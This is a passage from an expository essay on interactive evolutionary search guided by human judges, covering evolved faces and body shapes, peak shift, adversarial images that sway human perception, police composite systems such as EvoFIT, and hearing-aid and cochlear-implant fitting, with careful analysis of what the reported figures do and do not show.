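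The headphone experiment shows how large this effect can be. Each candidate was a curve that set the loudness of ten frequency bands. Over the eight generations, the average spread among a listener's five curves fell from 1.72 to 0.98 decibels. The experiment's settings suggest that the mutations could have become smaller even if listeners chose inconsistently. Ravizza and colleagues argue that they would not have, and take the reduced spread as a sign that the method can converge.

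To make a new curve, their program went through the bands of an old one. With probability 0.7, it replaced a band's setting with that of a randomly chosen curve, plus 0.2 times the difference between two others. The listener then chose between the old curve and the new one. If listeners had tossed coins, each setting would have had a probability q = 0.35 of changing in each generation. With N = 5 curves and F = 0.2, the variance among the curves would on average change each time by a factor of

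1 + 2qF² − (2q − q²)/N = 1 + 0.028 − 0.116 ≈ 0.91.

The 0.028 is the variety that mutation adds, and the 0.116 is the variety that copying from so few curves removes. After seven such steps, the spread would have fallen from 1.72 to about 1.25 decibels even if no one had listened to any of the curves. That is nearly two-thirds of the fall measured in the experiment.

The listeners' choices did make some difference. In a follow-up test, 22 people preferred the best-ranked evolved curve to the starting curve, though the average ratings were close (3.74 and 3.51 out of five). Ravizza and colleagues suggest that the starting curve may already have been near what people like, since they based it on the best-rated curves from an earlier study. This comparison is the main evidence that the search found something better, and the narrowing of the curves adds little.

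Researchers can separate users' preferences from chance by repeating a search from different random starting points and by running the same program with random choices in place of the users' choices. If a feature keeps evolving with real users but not with random choices, people are probably selecting it. The same test applies when faces evolved by different people look alike.

### Getting more search out of the same user

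Some researchers deal with fatigue by training a model to predict the user's ratings or by spreading the work over many people. Others keep one person as the judge and try to make judging easier. To the extent that they succeed, they also remove some of the protection a short search gives.

A coarser rating scale is the easiest change to make. Nobody can reliably tell a 62 from a 63 on a 100-point scale, and trying is tiring. Takagi reports that scales with five or seven levels significantly reduced fatigue in tests with users. In simulations, the lost precision slowed the search noticeably only after tens or hundreds of generations, by which time a real user would have stopped.

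Paired comparison helps most with sounds and films, since it is easier to compare two melodies than to remember 20. A knockout tournament among n candidates needs only n − 1 comparisons, but only the winner's rank is reliable, because the second-best candidate may lose to the winner in the first round. Quiroz and colleagues describe a hearing-aid study in which users found pairs easier to judge than whole populations and needed about the same number of generations either way.

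In *Paired Comparison-based Interactive Differential Evolution*, Takagi and Pallez (2009) used simulated users and a population of 16 to test the method that the headphone study later adapted. In this method, each new candidate competes only with the one it would replace. It became significantly better than its rivals after about 10 generations on the simplest task, but only after about 40 on the harder ones. At 16 comparisons per generation, 40 generations take 640 comparisons, so most people would stop before seeing the benefit. When Pei and Takagi wrote their survey, they were still testing whether the method reduces fatigue in real users.

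Takagi also describes a simpler aid for judging sounds. The program marked the best sound so far and let users replay it, which worked significantly better than relying on memory. A fixed point of comparison should also make the rating scale drift less.

To avoid a small population, Quiroz and colleagues kept 100 strings but showed the simulated user only nine. After each pick, their program scored all the other strings by how many positions matched the chosen one. With a pick in every generation, this did as well as a conventional search in which the user rated all 10 members of a population for 20 generations. They call this a tenfold reduction in feedback, because the user made 20 picks instead of 200 ratings. But a person making those picks would still have to look at 180 strings, only 20 fewer than in the conventional search.

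Letting the program breed several generations between picks saved the user more work. With one pick every five generations, 20 picks produced best strings with 75 to 77 ones, compared with 66 to 70 when the user picked in every generation.

OneMax is an easy test for this method. Scoring by similarity rewards everything about the chosen string, including its faults. If the user picks a string with 60 ones, the perfect string matches it in only 60 places and scores worse than an exact copy. The search still improves because the user keeps picking better strings and every position counts towards the goal. In a picture, many features may not matter to the user, and similarity scoring would spread those as much as the ones that do.

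Besides choosing between candidates, users can also fix parts of them. Takagi describes a program for assembling faces that lets the user lock a feature, such as the eyes, so that it stops changing. In tests, locking made each step take 30% longer, but the search converged fast enough to make up for this, and the final faces were significantly closer to the target. Locking should also reduce hitchhiking, since a user who likes a face for its eyes can keep them while the nose continues to change.

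Boschetti and Takagi, in *Visualization of EC Landscape to Accelerate EC Conversion*, let users steer the search with a map. The program plots the candidates in two dimensions, coloured by score, and the user points to where the best solution probably lies. On a mathematical test problem, five people using the map with 20 candidates did about as well as an ordinary search with 100 to 1,000. The second test was to work out the position and shape of dense underground rocks from gravity measurements. The map gave a closer fit to the measurements in all eight runs. The smallest improvement lowered the misfit from 0.21 to 0.20, and the largest lowered it from 0.50 to 0.42.

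Both tests used a formula to score the candidates, so they show that people can help steer a search but not what happens when the same people also judge the results. Even with a formula, a better score did not always mean a visibly better answer. Boschetti and Takagi wrote that the best reconstructions from the two methods seemed comparable in quality, although the one from the map took 13 generations and the other took 20.

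## Which features evolve when people choose by appearance

Faces and bodies are a good test of whether live selection exaggerates cues, because researchers can measure what evolves and compare it with real people. People rely on perceptual shortcuts, cues that usually signal quality or identity, but a search can produce these cues without either. For example, clear skin usually suggests health, but a computer can draw clear skin on any face.

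### Evolving a beautiful face

In 1993, the psychologists Victor Johnston and Melissa Franklin asked men and women to evolve the most beautiful female face they could, using a program called FacePrints. Johnston's *Evaluating a New Technique for Improving Eyewitness Identification* describes a version of the program for witnesses to crimes. A string of 35 ones and zeros specifies each face, with seven digits each for the hair, eyes, nose, mouth and chin. Five of the seven select one of 32 versions of the feature, and the other two set its position or spacing. This allows 2^35 faces, or about 34 billion.

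The user sees 20 faces, one at a time, and rates each from one to nine. A face's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its rating, so a face rated eight has, on average, four times as many offspring as a face rated two. The program then crosses and mutates the parents' strings, much as Sims's program did with formulas.

The beautiful faces that people evolved had fuller lips and a shorter lower face than the average woman. Chance alone wouldn't push separate searches in the same direction, but the program might. If its 32 mouths had fuller lips than most women, every search would start with full lips, and even a user who rated at random would end with them. Faces evolved from random ratings would therefore be a better baseline than the population average.

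The fixed set of features also limits how far a search can exaggerate. The search can combine the fullest lips with the smallest chin, a pairing that may be rare in real life, but it can't make the lips fuller than the fullest in the set.

*Do You Love This Face?* (Lemley, 2000) describes a similar search that Johnston later ran on a website. It began with 16 computer-generated female faces, and about 10,000 people rated faces as they evolved. The winning face was what researchers in the field call "hyperfemale", meaning that it exaggerated how women's faces differ from men's, with features such as a smaller jaw and plumper lips. Having 10,000 raters averages out much of the noise in individual ratings, but all of them contributed to a single search, so features that spread by chance in a population of 16 could have survived however many people voted.

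### Breeding faces by averaging them

*Evolving Attractive Faces Using Morphing Technology and a Genetic Algorithm*, by Wong, Karimi and colleagues (2008), used a different method. The researchers photographed 250 women aged 18 to 25 and used morphing software, which blends photographs, to make 30 synthetic parent faces. Seventeen trained volunteers rated each face from 1 to 10. A program then picked 30 pairs, favouring attractive faces, and morphed each pair into one new face. The researchers repeated this until they had four new generations. A group of 100 surgeons, cosmetology students and undergraduates later rated the faces from every generation.

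The scores rose each time, and the later faces tended to be oval, with arched eyebrows and full lips. Wong and colleagues describe the third and fourth generations as "profoundly similar". The raters may have shared an ideal that the search found, but blending would have made the faces similar anyway.

Suppose each new face is an equal mix of two faces picked at random. Each measurement, such as nose width, is then the average of two independent values, which halves the variance. After four generations, the variance is a sixteenth of its original value and the standard deviation is a quarter. The last two columns of the table show what this blending would do without raters.

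| Generation | Average score | Standard deviation of scores | Variation left by random blending (standard deviation) | Most parent faces in one blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | 3.66 | 0.60 | 100% | 1 |
| First | 4.59 | 0.73 | 71% | 2 |
| Second | 5.50 | 0.62 | 50% | 4 |
| Third | 6.23 | 0.31 | 35% | 8 |
| Fourth | 6.39 | 0.24 | 25% | 16 |

Blending may also account for much of the rise in scores. Rhodes (2006), in *The Evolutionary Psychology of Facial Beauty*, reviews experiments in which people found blended faces more attractive than most of the faces that went into them. The blends became more attractive as researchers added faces, up to about 16. Four rounds of morphing can combine 16 parents. Across 45 samples of faces, Rhodes found an average correlation of 0.52 between attractiveness and closeness to the average face. For real, unaltered faces, the correlation was 0.40.

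The early blended faces were appealing partly because blending smooths the skin and gives a soft-focus look, and people like both. This is a small example of a perceptual shortcut, since the smoothness came from the software and not from anyone's skin. Blends remained attractive in later experiments that gave every image the same complexion, so these effects don't explain all of their appeal.

When the morphing study came out, the blogger Dienekes (2008) noticed the problem and suggested comparing the evolved faces with faces bred at random. Repeating the experiment with other women wouldn't show whether the raters' choices shaped the faces, since blending pulls every run towards the average face. The study does report that lip thickness, nose width and eyebrow arch height correlated with the scores, so the raters probably had some influence on those features.

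Morphing also can't exaggerate any single measurement. The width of a blended nose falls between the widths of the two originals, so every measurement in the fourth generation stays within the range of the original 30 faces.

### Evolving bodies with thousands of raters

In *The multivariate evolution of female body shape in an artificial digital ecosystem*, Brooks, Shelly and colleagues (2015) used a method without that limit. They took the measurements of 20 American women and added small random changes to 24 traits, such as waist girth and leg length. They used the results to build computer images of 120 bodies with uniform grey skin, which a few thousand people rated online. The half rated more attractive became the parents of the next generation, each passing on its measurements with new random changes. The experiment ran for eight generations, and about 60,000 people took part.

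Ten of the 24 traits moved by more than one standard deviation. Bodies became more slender, especially at the waist, and their legs grew longer. Waist size alone predicted attractiveness at least as well as the waist-to-hip ratio, which earlier research had emphasized.

Some of this change came from families dying out, not from exaggeration. *Is there really a single ideal body shape for women?*, the research team's article about the experiment in The Conversation, explains that the families descended from the heaviest women died out within the first few generations. Removing them makes the average body thinner even if the remaining families stay the same.

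Later changes came from the random variations. The five families that lasted longest started slender and evolved larger busts and more curves, against the overall trend in the population. More families survived than the researchers would have expected if raters had agreed on one ideal body. This is better evidence about taste than the morphing study, because the bodies never interbred, so blending couldn't make them alike.

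The selection was weak despite the many raters, because more raters make each cut more accurate but not stricter. If every surviving body leaves two offspring, a family line that lasts to the end has ranked in the better half seven times, which is about as selective as picking one body out of 128. A shift of one standard deviation is also well within the normal range, since about one person in six is at least that far above the average for any normally distributed trait. But the program let each trait vary separately, so waists could shrink while thighs grew, and some of the combinations might be rare or impossible in a living person.

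### Supernormal stimuli and peak shift

Biologists call an artificial object a supernormal stimulus if it draws a stronger response than the natural thing the response is for. In the best-known experiments, Niko Tinbergen and colleagues studied herring gull chicks, which peck at a red spot on a parent's bill to get food. The chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. Their response works well among gulls, where nothing looks like the rod.

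Peak shift is one way such a preference can arise through learning. In a 1959 experiment, Harley Hanson rewarded pigeons for pecking at 550-nanometre light but not at 555. When he later tested other colours, the birds pecked most at about 540. That colour had never earned them food, but they preferred it because it was further from the unrewarded one.

The usual explanation is that the reward creates a hump of attraction around one value and the lack of reward creates a smaller hump of avoidance around the other. If the rewarded value is 0, the unrewarded value is 1 and both humps have the same width, the response might be

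response(x) = e^(−x²/2) − 0.5 × e^(−(x − 1)²/2).

This peaks at about x = −0.29, past the rewarded value, and falls off beyond that. If people learn to tell women from men in the same way, the most appealing female face should be somewhat more feminine than average, but a very feminine face should be less appealing.

Ratings of altered photographs roughly fit this prediction. *Attractiveness Evaluation and Identity of Self-face* (2021) reports ratings of women's faces at many steps between masculine and feminine. Men's average rating rose from 4.27 for the original faces to 4.47 when the faces were 10% more feminine, then fell to 4.40 at 20% and 4.20 at 30%. Women's average rose only from 4.77 to 4.80 before falling. The peak is slight, given that individual ratings varied by more than a point. The drop on the masculine side is much clearer, and men's average fell to 3.90 when the faces were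 30% more masculine.

Lemley reports stronger evidence from the psychologist David Perrett, who blended the faces of women rated attractive and compared the result with a blend of a larger, random set. People preferred the attractive blend, and preferred it even more when Perrett exaggerated its differences from the random one. The psychologist Judith Langlois objected that Perrett had made people choose between the two. When her team let people rate similar faces from one to five, the difference in ratings disappeared, and people said the faces looked like twins.

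Both findings could be right, because a preference may be too weak to change a rating but strong enough to sway a forced choice. This matters for evolutionary search, which can act on that small preference in every generation. If the judges consistently prefer the same direction of change, steps they hardly notice can add up to a visible exaggeration.

People don't prefer exaggeration of every cue. In *Effects of sexual dimorphism on facial attractiveness* (1998), people in Britain and Japan preferred men's faces with slightly feminine shapes to average or more masculine ones. Making a face more masculine made the man seem more dominant, but also colder and less honest. One cue can affect several judgments, so a search guided by people's choices can stop before the cue becomes extreme.

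The searches described so far found that people's preferences differ from the average in certain directions, and peak shift plausibly explains some of these differences. None of the searches clearly produced a supernormal stimulus. The two face-breeding methods could not push any individual feature beyond its starting range, and the bodies changed too little to show what happens outside the normal range.

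### Small changes that alter what people see

Researchers have also used their knowledge of neural networks to look for more serious flaws in human perception. An adversarial example is an image with small, calculated changes that make a network misclassify it. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether such changes also mislead people. They used ten networks to calculate each alteration and added a stage that imitates the blurring in the human eye. They changed colour values by up to 32 on a scale from 0 to 255, which was noticeable but did not hide the subject.

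Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by random patterns that interrupted further viewing. They chose between two answers, such as cat and dog. As a control, the researchers turned the alteration upside down before adding it to the picture. The flipped alteration was just as strong but no longer fit the picture, and it had almost no effect on the networks.

People made more mistakes when the alteration was the right way up. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, put the increase at 4 to 9 percentage points. In another test, both available answers were wrong. For example, people had to choose between cat and dog for a picture of an aeroplane altered so that networks would call it a dog. They chose the answer the alteration favoured more often than chance, so the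 alteration did more than make the pictures hard to see. With unlimited time, people generally recognized the altered pictures correctly.

Veerabadran and colleagues then tried weaker alterations with no time limit. In three experiments with about 390 people each, participants saw two versions of the same picture and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. They agreed with the networks about 4 to 6 percentage points more often than chance. In one experiment, some pictures had been altered in two directions, and people's answers changed with the question, which shows that they weren't simply choosing the sharper image.

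The weakest alteration in that experiment changed colour values by no more than two levels, and people followed it 52% of the time. A network that wasn't used to make the alteration followed it 85.3% of the time. An effect as small as the one on people would be hard to see in one user's choices but could show up in a large vote. If every voter independently had a 52% chance of following the alteration, about 1,700 voters would give it a majority 95% of the time.

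*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) reports much larger effects. The researchers altered pictures of animals using networks that were trained to resist adversarial examples and that respond to images more as people do. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal. With the largest alterations in the main comparison, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

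These alterations were less than a quarter as large as the typical difference between two photographs. Neither alterations of the same size from an ordinary network nor mixing in part of a real photograph of the intended animal had much effect. The results were much the same for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so haste doesn't explain them.

It's less clear that the people were wrong, because if someone alters a picture of a dog until most viewers see a bird, it may now be a picture of a bird. Elsayed and colleagues could call their viewers' answers mistakes because people with more time still saw the original animal. They point out that research on misleading people without a time limit would need a better standard than human labels. Not every image that fools a network affects people. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human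 vision?*, found that people's agreement with networks fell almost to chance once they controlled for the choice of images and answers.

In all of these experiments, a model searched for the pictures and people judged only the finished ones. The network used by Gaziv and colleagues could calculate how to adjust all 150,528 colour values in a picture at once, and the program repeated this hundreds of times or more. A person choosing one picture out of 20 gives a search far less guidance.

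A live search through random pixel changes would also have trouble starting. Gaziv and colleagues estimate that random changes of the size they used don't affect what people recognize. The user would see 20 slightly grainy pictures of the same dog, with no reason to prefer the one that was a tiny step closer to a bird. Live selection has changed lips, jaws and waists because people could see those differences from the first generation. On its own, it has not produced anything like the alterations found using neural networks. Removing the reward model may therefore take away a powerful tool for finding people's weaknesses, though people would still have them.

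### When an exaggerated face is an exploit

A beautiful face with an unusually small jaw is a success if the user only wants a picture they like, such as one bred for their own wall, but it could be a failure if the user wants a realistic portrait.

Evolutionary psychologists sometimes describe attractiveness as a judgment of a potential partner's health and reproductive potential (*What Is an Attractive Body?*, 2012). Johnston likewise interprets the winning face from the website as a display of "maximum fertility cues". On this view, the picture looks like a trick because it has the signs of fertility but can't have children.

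The people rating faces were looking for a beautiful picture, not a mate, whatever the evolutionary origin of their preferences. It's also uncertain how well attractive features signal health. Rhodes discusses the possibility that some preferences are by-products of how brains process information, in which case a face that exploits them doesn't give a false signal of health. Synthetic faces have no health to measure, so experiments with them can't show whether selection for beauty makes health better or worse.

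*Human facial beauty* (Johnston, Solomon and colleagues, 2003) proposes using evolved faces to help patients and surgeons plan operations. The patient's reaction to a picture is then only evidence of how satisfied they will be with the actual face. Johnston told Lemley that a small jaw may be less efficient for eating, a drawback that people can't see when rating portraits.

People choose fashion models largely by how they look. The Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, reported in 2026 that the estimated body fat of models in the United States barely overlapped with that of the general population. Even "plus-size" models were below the average. This may be the intended result for a designer who wants a particular look, but it is a failure if the selection is also supposed to protect the models' health.

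Milan Fashion Week set a minimum body mass index, a measure of weight relative to height, and the number of extremely thin models then fell. *Bodies in fashion* (2026), an article from the Technical University of Denmark, reports no similar effect in France, which relied on doctors' certificates instead. Other differences between the two countries could have contributed. Still, Milan's rule added a measurement that designers could not override, and it did not require their taste to change.

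## Police composites and hearing aids checked against outside measures

The only way to find out whether an evolved face is beautiful is to ask people, so it is hard to separate a judge's mistakes from the judge's taste. Two practical uses of interactive evolution allow a better test. When a witness evolves a picture of a suspect, researchers can show it to people who know the suspect and count how many recognize the face. When someone evolves the settings of a hearing device, researchers can play sentences and count the words the person repeats correctly. In both cases the judgement J is an impression, and researchers can measure V separately.

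### How a witness evolves a face

Traditionally, a witness described the suspect to a police operator, who built a composite by choosing eyes, a nose and a mouth from a library of photographs. But people are poor at describing faces, which they tend to see as wholes. They may notice that a face has changed without being able to say that the nose is different. When witnesses worked from memory, other people recognized at best about 20% of these composites.

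The system that Frowd, Hancock and Carson (2004) describe in *EvoFIT* relies on recognition instead. They photographed 72 young white men and used principal components analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the main ways their faces differed. Some components describe shape, such as the distances between features, and others describe patterns of light and dark. A list of numbers, one for each component, specifies a complete new face. A small change in any number changes the face slightly. In Johnston's FacePrints, by contrast, a mutation could replace one nose with a completely different one.

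The witness first chooses a hairstyle, and the program puts it on 18 random faces. The witness picks about six that look most like the suspect and says which is best. The program then makes new faces by mixing the numbers that encode the chosen ones, replacing about one in ten of those numbers with a random value. The best face gets twice as many chances to contribute to the new faces as each of the others, and it also returns unchanged on the next screen. The process repeats until the witness accepts the likeness.

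### What the witness's approval was worth

In the first test, 30 people each studied a photograph of a celebrity for a minute and then made a composite with EvoFIT. Another 30 used E-FIT, one of the older systems that assemble faces from parts. Other volunteers correctly named 10% of the EvoFIT composites and 17% of the E-FIT ones, after an adjustment for volunteers who didn't know the celebrities.

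Frowd and colleagues attributed the difference to age. The celebrities were 47 on average, but people guessed that the EvoFIT faces were about 32. The program was trained only on young men's faces, so even a witness with perfect judgement would have struggled to evolve an older face. The later tests used younger targets and included PROfit, another system that builds faces from parts.

| How people made the composites | EvoFIT | E-FIT | PROfit |
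|---|---|---|---|
| From memory, just after studying a famous face | 10% | 17% | – |
| With a photograph of a young celebrity in view | 25% | – | – |
| Two days after seeing an unfamiliar celebrity | 3.6% | 0% | 1.3% |
| Two days after seeing an unfamiliar footballer, with improved software | 8.5% | – | 3.7% |

The last two tests are the most realistic, because a witness usually doesn't know the offender and has to wait before making a composite. EvoFIT did better than the older systems in both, but recognition rates were very low for all the systems. In the test with unfamiliar celebrities, volunteers recognized only two of the ten EvoFIT composites at all. The last test was a fairer comparison than the first, because one person operated both systems, whereas in the first a different researcher operated each.

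In the first test, each witness also estimated, as a percentage, how closely the finished composite resembled the target. The correlation between these estimates and the naming rates was 0.26, so the estimates accounted for only about 7% of the variation in recognition. With 30 composites, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.6, so this doesn't prove that the witnesses' opinions were worthless. For E-FIT the correlation was 0.14, which suggests that witnesses' opinions were a weak guide even without evolution.

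The number of generations didn't predict recognition either (the correlation was −0.20). Longer searches showed no sign of helping, but this isn't good evidence of overoptimization, since witnesses who remembered the face poorly may have searched longer. A better test would have separate groups of people try to name the person from the best face in each generation, to see whether recognition peaked before the witness's rating did.

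Despite this weak correlation, the main evidence for the composite's quality in EvoFIT's first reported police case was the witness's satisfaction. The witness, a victim of a series of sexual offences in southern England, reached what she considered a very good likeness after three generations and was still satisfied two weeks later. Frowd and colleagues cite this satisfaction and her view that the picture was better than earlier composites. She may have been right, but the laboratory results give little reason to rely on such judgments.

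### Hiding the hair

*'Co-evolving' a new way to catch criminals* (Frowd, Skelton and colleagues, 2025) reports that people familiar with the target recognized only about 5% of the early composites. The developers' first breakthrough was to change what witnesses saw while choosing. People who know someone recognize a composite mainly by its internal features (the eyes, brows, nose and mouth), but the hair, ears and neck were drawing witnesses' attention away from these.

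The developers first blurred the outer features during selection. They also added controls for adjusting the whole evolved face, so the witness could make it look heavier, healthier or more outgoing. With both changes, people correctly named about 25% of composites of an unfamiliar face that the witness had seen two days before.

Later the developers hid the outer features completely and had witnesses add them near the end. They also shortened the interview before the selection. The interviewer still asked the witness to recall the face freely, but no longer prompted for more detail. With both changes, correct naming rose to 45%.

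Unlike a taste for full lips or small jaws, the hair couldn't by itself give one face an advantage over another, because every face on the screen had the same hair. But it could make the differences that mattered harder to see. In 2004, the developers had already noticed that the shared hairstyle made the faces look very similar and hard to choose between. If that was the main problem, the hair mostly added noise to the witnesses' choices. It might also have added bias, for example if a slightly wrong hairstyle led witnesses to prefer the wrong face shape to go with it.

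In either case, the developers reduced the judge's errors without replacing the judge. The witness had the same memory but could compare the relevant features more easily. Lang and colleagues showed how judges can go wrong when they see too little of what an AI system did, but these witnesses did better when they saw less of each face. The developers needed the naming tests to discover this improvement, because a witness who is satisfied with a composite can't tell whether anyone else will recognize it.

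The rise from 5% to 45% doesn't show how much hiding the hair helped, because each step combined two changes and the experiments used different faces and witnesses. But a separate project found that composites were best when witnesses selected and adjusted the internal features alone. Further research found that witnesses do better still if they concentrate on the area around the eyes, both in the interview and while choosing faces. In another experiment, witnesses who operated the program themselves produced composites that people named correctly about 50% of the time.

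### Results in police investigations

In a six-month trial by Lancashire police, 20% of EvoFIT composites led directly to the identification of a suspect. In a 12-month trial in Derbyshire, someone suggested a name in 44% of cases, and 19.3% of all cases led to an arrest. Most cases with a suggested name therefore did not lead to an arrest.

*Catching more offenders with EvoFIT facial composites* (Frowd, Hancock and colleagues, 2011) reports on four police audits. Composites led to an arrest in 25.4% of all cases, and in 38.5% of cases in the forces that used the shorter interview. *Catching even more offenders with EvoFIT facial composites* (Frowd, Pitchford and colleagues, 2012) describes a trial of a newer version in Humberside. Police used it in 35 investigations and identified a suspect in 21 of them (60%). Six of these cases ended in a conviction, or 29% of the identifications and 17%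 of the investigations.

The Humberside rate was four times that of the force's previous system, but nobody assigned cases to the two systems at random. Officers may have used EvoFIT when they had better witnesses, or may have publicized its pictures more widely. The procedures also changed from one trial to the next, and EvoFIT's developers took part in the evaluations. With only 35 cases, sampling error alone means the underlying rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 44% and 74%.

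An identification in a police case is also weaker evidence than a correct name in the laboratory, because the suspect may be innocent. Convictions are a stricter measure, but they depend on other evidence too. In a Lancashire case from 2007, two people named the face in a composite. Officers then found the victim's stolen property at the suspect's home, and other visitors to the park where the crime took place picked the suspect out of an identity parade. Police could therefore check the name against evidence that didn't depend on the composite's likeness.

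In their 2025 account, Frowd and colleagues credit EvoFIT with about 5,000 identifications and 1,500 convictions in more than 8,500 investigations. They estimated these totals from the field trials rather than counting actual outcomes. The Humberside rates would give similar totals, since 60% of 8,500 is 5,100 identifications and 29% of those is about 1,480 convictions. If they used those rates, the totals depend heavily on 35 cases from a single force. The earlier trials had much lower rates.

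Field rates can be higher than laboratory rates even when the pictures are no better. A laboratory naming rate is the chance that one person who knows the target will recognize the composite. Police need only one person to come forward. If each acquaintance had an independent 5% chance of recognizing the face, the chance that at least one of 20 would do so is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

Police also publish the time and place of the crime, which helps people guess who the composite shows. This makes it misleading to compare police results for a new system with laboratory results for an old one.

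Solomon, Gibson and Mist make a similar comparison for EFIT-V, another evolutionary system, in *Interactive Evolutionary Generation of Facial Composites for Locating Suspects in Criminal Investigations*. The witness picks one of nine faces, and the next screen shows that face with eight mutated copies. West Yorkshire police reported that EFIT-V led to a correct identification in 55% of cases over a year with more than 400 interviews. Solomon and colleagues contrast this figure with academic studies in which success rates for older systems were as low as 5%. The West Yorkshire trial was much larger than the one in Humberside, but the comparison has the same problem.

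EFIT-V's designers first asked witnesses to rate each face from 0 to 10, but the ratings were inconsistent and made the search erratic. Choosing between two faces at a time was simple but took too long, so the designers settled on having witnesses pick one face from nine. In simulations, a perfectly consistent witness needed an average of 42 generations to reach an acceptable likeness. Real witnesses usually finish in 2 to 25 generations because they can also change features directly, for example by asking for a wider nose, so a successful composite is only partly the result of selection.

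### Choosing how speech should sound

An audiologist usually fits a hearing aid by measuring which pure tones a person can hear and setting the amplification to compensate. With interactive evolution, the user instead judges how speech or music sounds with different settings. Takagi reports that this produced higher satisfaction and better understanding of speech than conventional fitting.

Başkent, Eiler and Edwards (2007), in *Using Genetic Algorithms with Subjective Input from Human Subjects*, designed a test in which they already knew the best answer. Nine people with normal hearing listened to artificially distorted speech. Three controls set the distortion, with 4,845 possible combinations, and the researchers expected the least distorted one to be the easiest to understand. The listeners heard pairs of sentences and chose the more intelligible one, or said there was no difference.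 Each generation of the genetic algorithm had six settings, which made 15 pairs.

The search took eight generations on average, or about 120 comparisons in 25 minutes. In tests afterward, listeners on average recognized speech about as well with the settings they had evolved as with the best setting. Each listener repeated the search three times, and a few runs ended with clearly poorer settings. Başkent and colleagues attribute these mainly to the randomness of the search and the rule for stopping it, because most listeners' preferences agreed well with their measured scores.

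This is good evidence that live judgements can guide a search towards a measurable target. However, the researchers asked the listeners about the target itself, and people can usually tell when they have failed to make out a word. It is less clear that listeners would guide the search as well if they chose the sentence that sounded more pleasant.

In *Effect of spectral change enhancement for the hearing impaired*, Chen, Baer and Moore (2013) used a genetic algorithm to adjust sound processing that makes changes in speech stand out more. People with hearing loss chose the settings by how clear the speech sounded. With their chosen settings, they understood about 14 percentage points more speech in steady noise, at the harder of two noise levels, than with no processing. The overall improvement was also larger than in an earlier study that gave everyone the same settings.

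People may need different hearing aid settings, so a choice that differs from other people's isn't necessarily a mistake. Durant, Wakefield and colleagues (2004), in *Efficient Perceptual Tuning of Hearing Aids With Genetic Algorithms*, had 16 people adjust how a hearing aid suppresses the whistling caused by acoustic feedback. Preferences varied greatly from person to person, but each person's preferences changed little on retesting. Random errors would not have produced such stable differences.

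Replacing the listener with a formula can also cause problems. *Evolutionary Optimization for Hearing Aids of Computational Auditory Scene Analysis* describes a search that scored settings with a standard formula for speech transmission. In a first listening test, people's assessments disagreed with the formula's scores. That disagreement alone doesn't show whether the assessments or the scores better predicted how much speech people would understand.

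### When the preferred setting was not clearly better

Preference and performance agreed less well when people chose settings for music. Parker (2011), in *Music Perception of Cochlear Implant Recipients Using a Genetic Algorithm MAP*, studied seven adults with cochlear implants, which stimulate the auditory nerve through electrodes in the inner ear. Each adult took an average of 35 minutes to evolve a setting for music, then compared it with their usual setting for four weeks.

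As a group, they found the new setting slightly better for music. They also identified melodies more accurately with it, but were worse at telling which of two notes half an octave apart was higher. Two of the seven kept the new setting. No single setting is correct, because someone may reasonably give up some pitch accuracy for music that sounds better.

Comfort caused a sharper conflict in a French experiment. In *Interactive evolution for cochlear implants fitting*, Legrand, Bourgeois-Republique and colleagues worked with a patient who had received an implant ten years before and still understood speech poorly. For each of the implant's 15 electrodes, the program varied the range of intensities it could use. The patient then listened to ten sentences containing 78 words and rated the comfort of the sound from 0 to 10. The program scored each setting as

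R = words understood + 2.2 × comfort rating,

which gives a maximum of 100. Most of the score was therefore a measurement and not an opinion.

The best setting a clinician had found scored 48.5. The team tested 89 settings in a day and a half, and the best scored 91.5. The patient was delighted and went to lunch with the new setting. A couple of hours later, the patient reported that the new setting worked poorly in noisy places and that an older processor, which had scored 53, was still more comfortable.

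The words could contribute at most 78 of the 91.5 points, so at least 13.5 came from comfort, which corresponds to a comfort rating of at least 6 out of 10. The setting had seemed reasonably comfortable during a test of less than four minutes, and the problems appeared only with longer use.

A month later, the researchers tested the evolved setting again without telling the patient what it was. The patient understood 94% of the words, compared with 33% using the clinician's setting, but rated the evolved setting less comfortable than before. *Results on the fitting of Cochlear Implants* (Collet, 2007) reports that the patient then took the new setting home, where it eventually became comfortable as the brain adapted. The lunchtime judgement had therefore corrected the first rating, but it was also a poor guide to long-term comfort.

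The word count also revealed an error in the experts' reasoning. Manufacturers advised clinicians to give every working electrode as wide a range as possible, so that more information would reach the nerve. The evolved setting relied on only three electrodes. With just those three, the score was 82, and it fell to 58.5 when the researchers added two others that seemed to work normally. However, random settings also often beat the clinician's, so the improvement may be due more to trying unusual settings than to the evolutionary search.

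Two other patients found the sentences too difficult, so the researchers tested them mainly on consonants. After two weeks at home with both settings, each preferred the experimental one to the clinician's. The first patient recognized 33% of consonants with the experimental setting and 27% with the clinician's, and the second recognized 52% and 37%. But both recognized fewer whole words with the experimental setting (7 compared with 10 for the first patient, and 1 compared with 2 for the second). These numbers are too small to show which setting was better. The patients had also tired so quickly that the search barely got past random settings. Legrand and colleagues warn that patients often unconsciously try to meet a practitioner's expectations, which could also affect their preferences.

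A larger study reversed the usual method by choosing settings based on performance and asking patients about their preference afterwards. *Frequency Fitting Optimization Using Evolutionary Algorithm in Cochlear Implant Users* (2022) describes a program that changed which sound frequencies went to each electrode and kept the settings with which patients recognized the most words in noise. Average recognition rose from about 42% to 65%, and 23 of the 27 patients preferred the new setting and kept it.

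## Music and animation evolved by public vote

One person's patience limits a search for a face or a hearing-aid setting, but thousands of people can share the work. The body-shape experiment used about 60,000 people to rate eight generations thoroughly. A crowd can also extend a search to more generations if each person gives a few ratings and the next person takes over. People have evolved music and animations this way, and these searches are the closest thing to a test of what happens when live judges keep selecting far beyond the usual 10 or 20 generations.

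### Breeding eight-second loops

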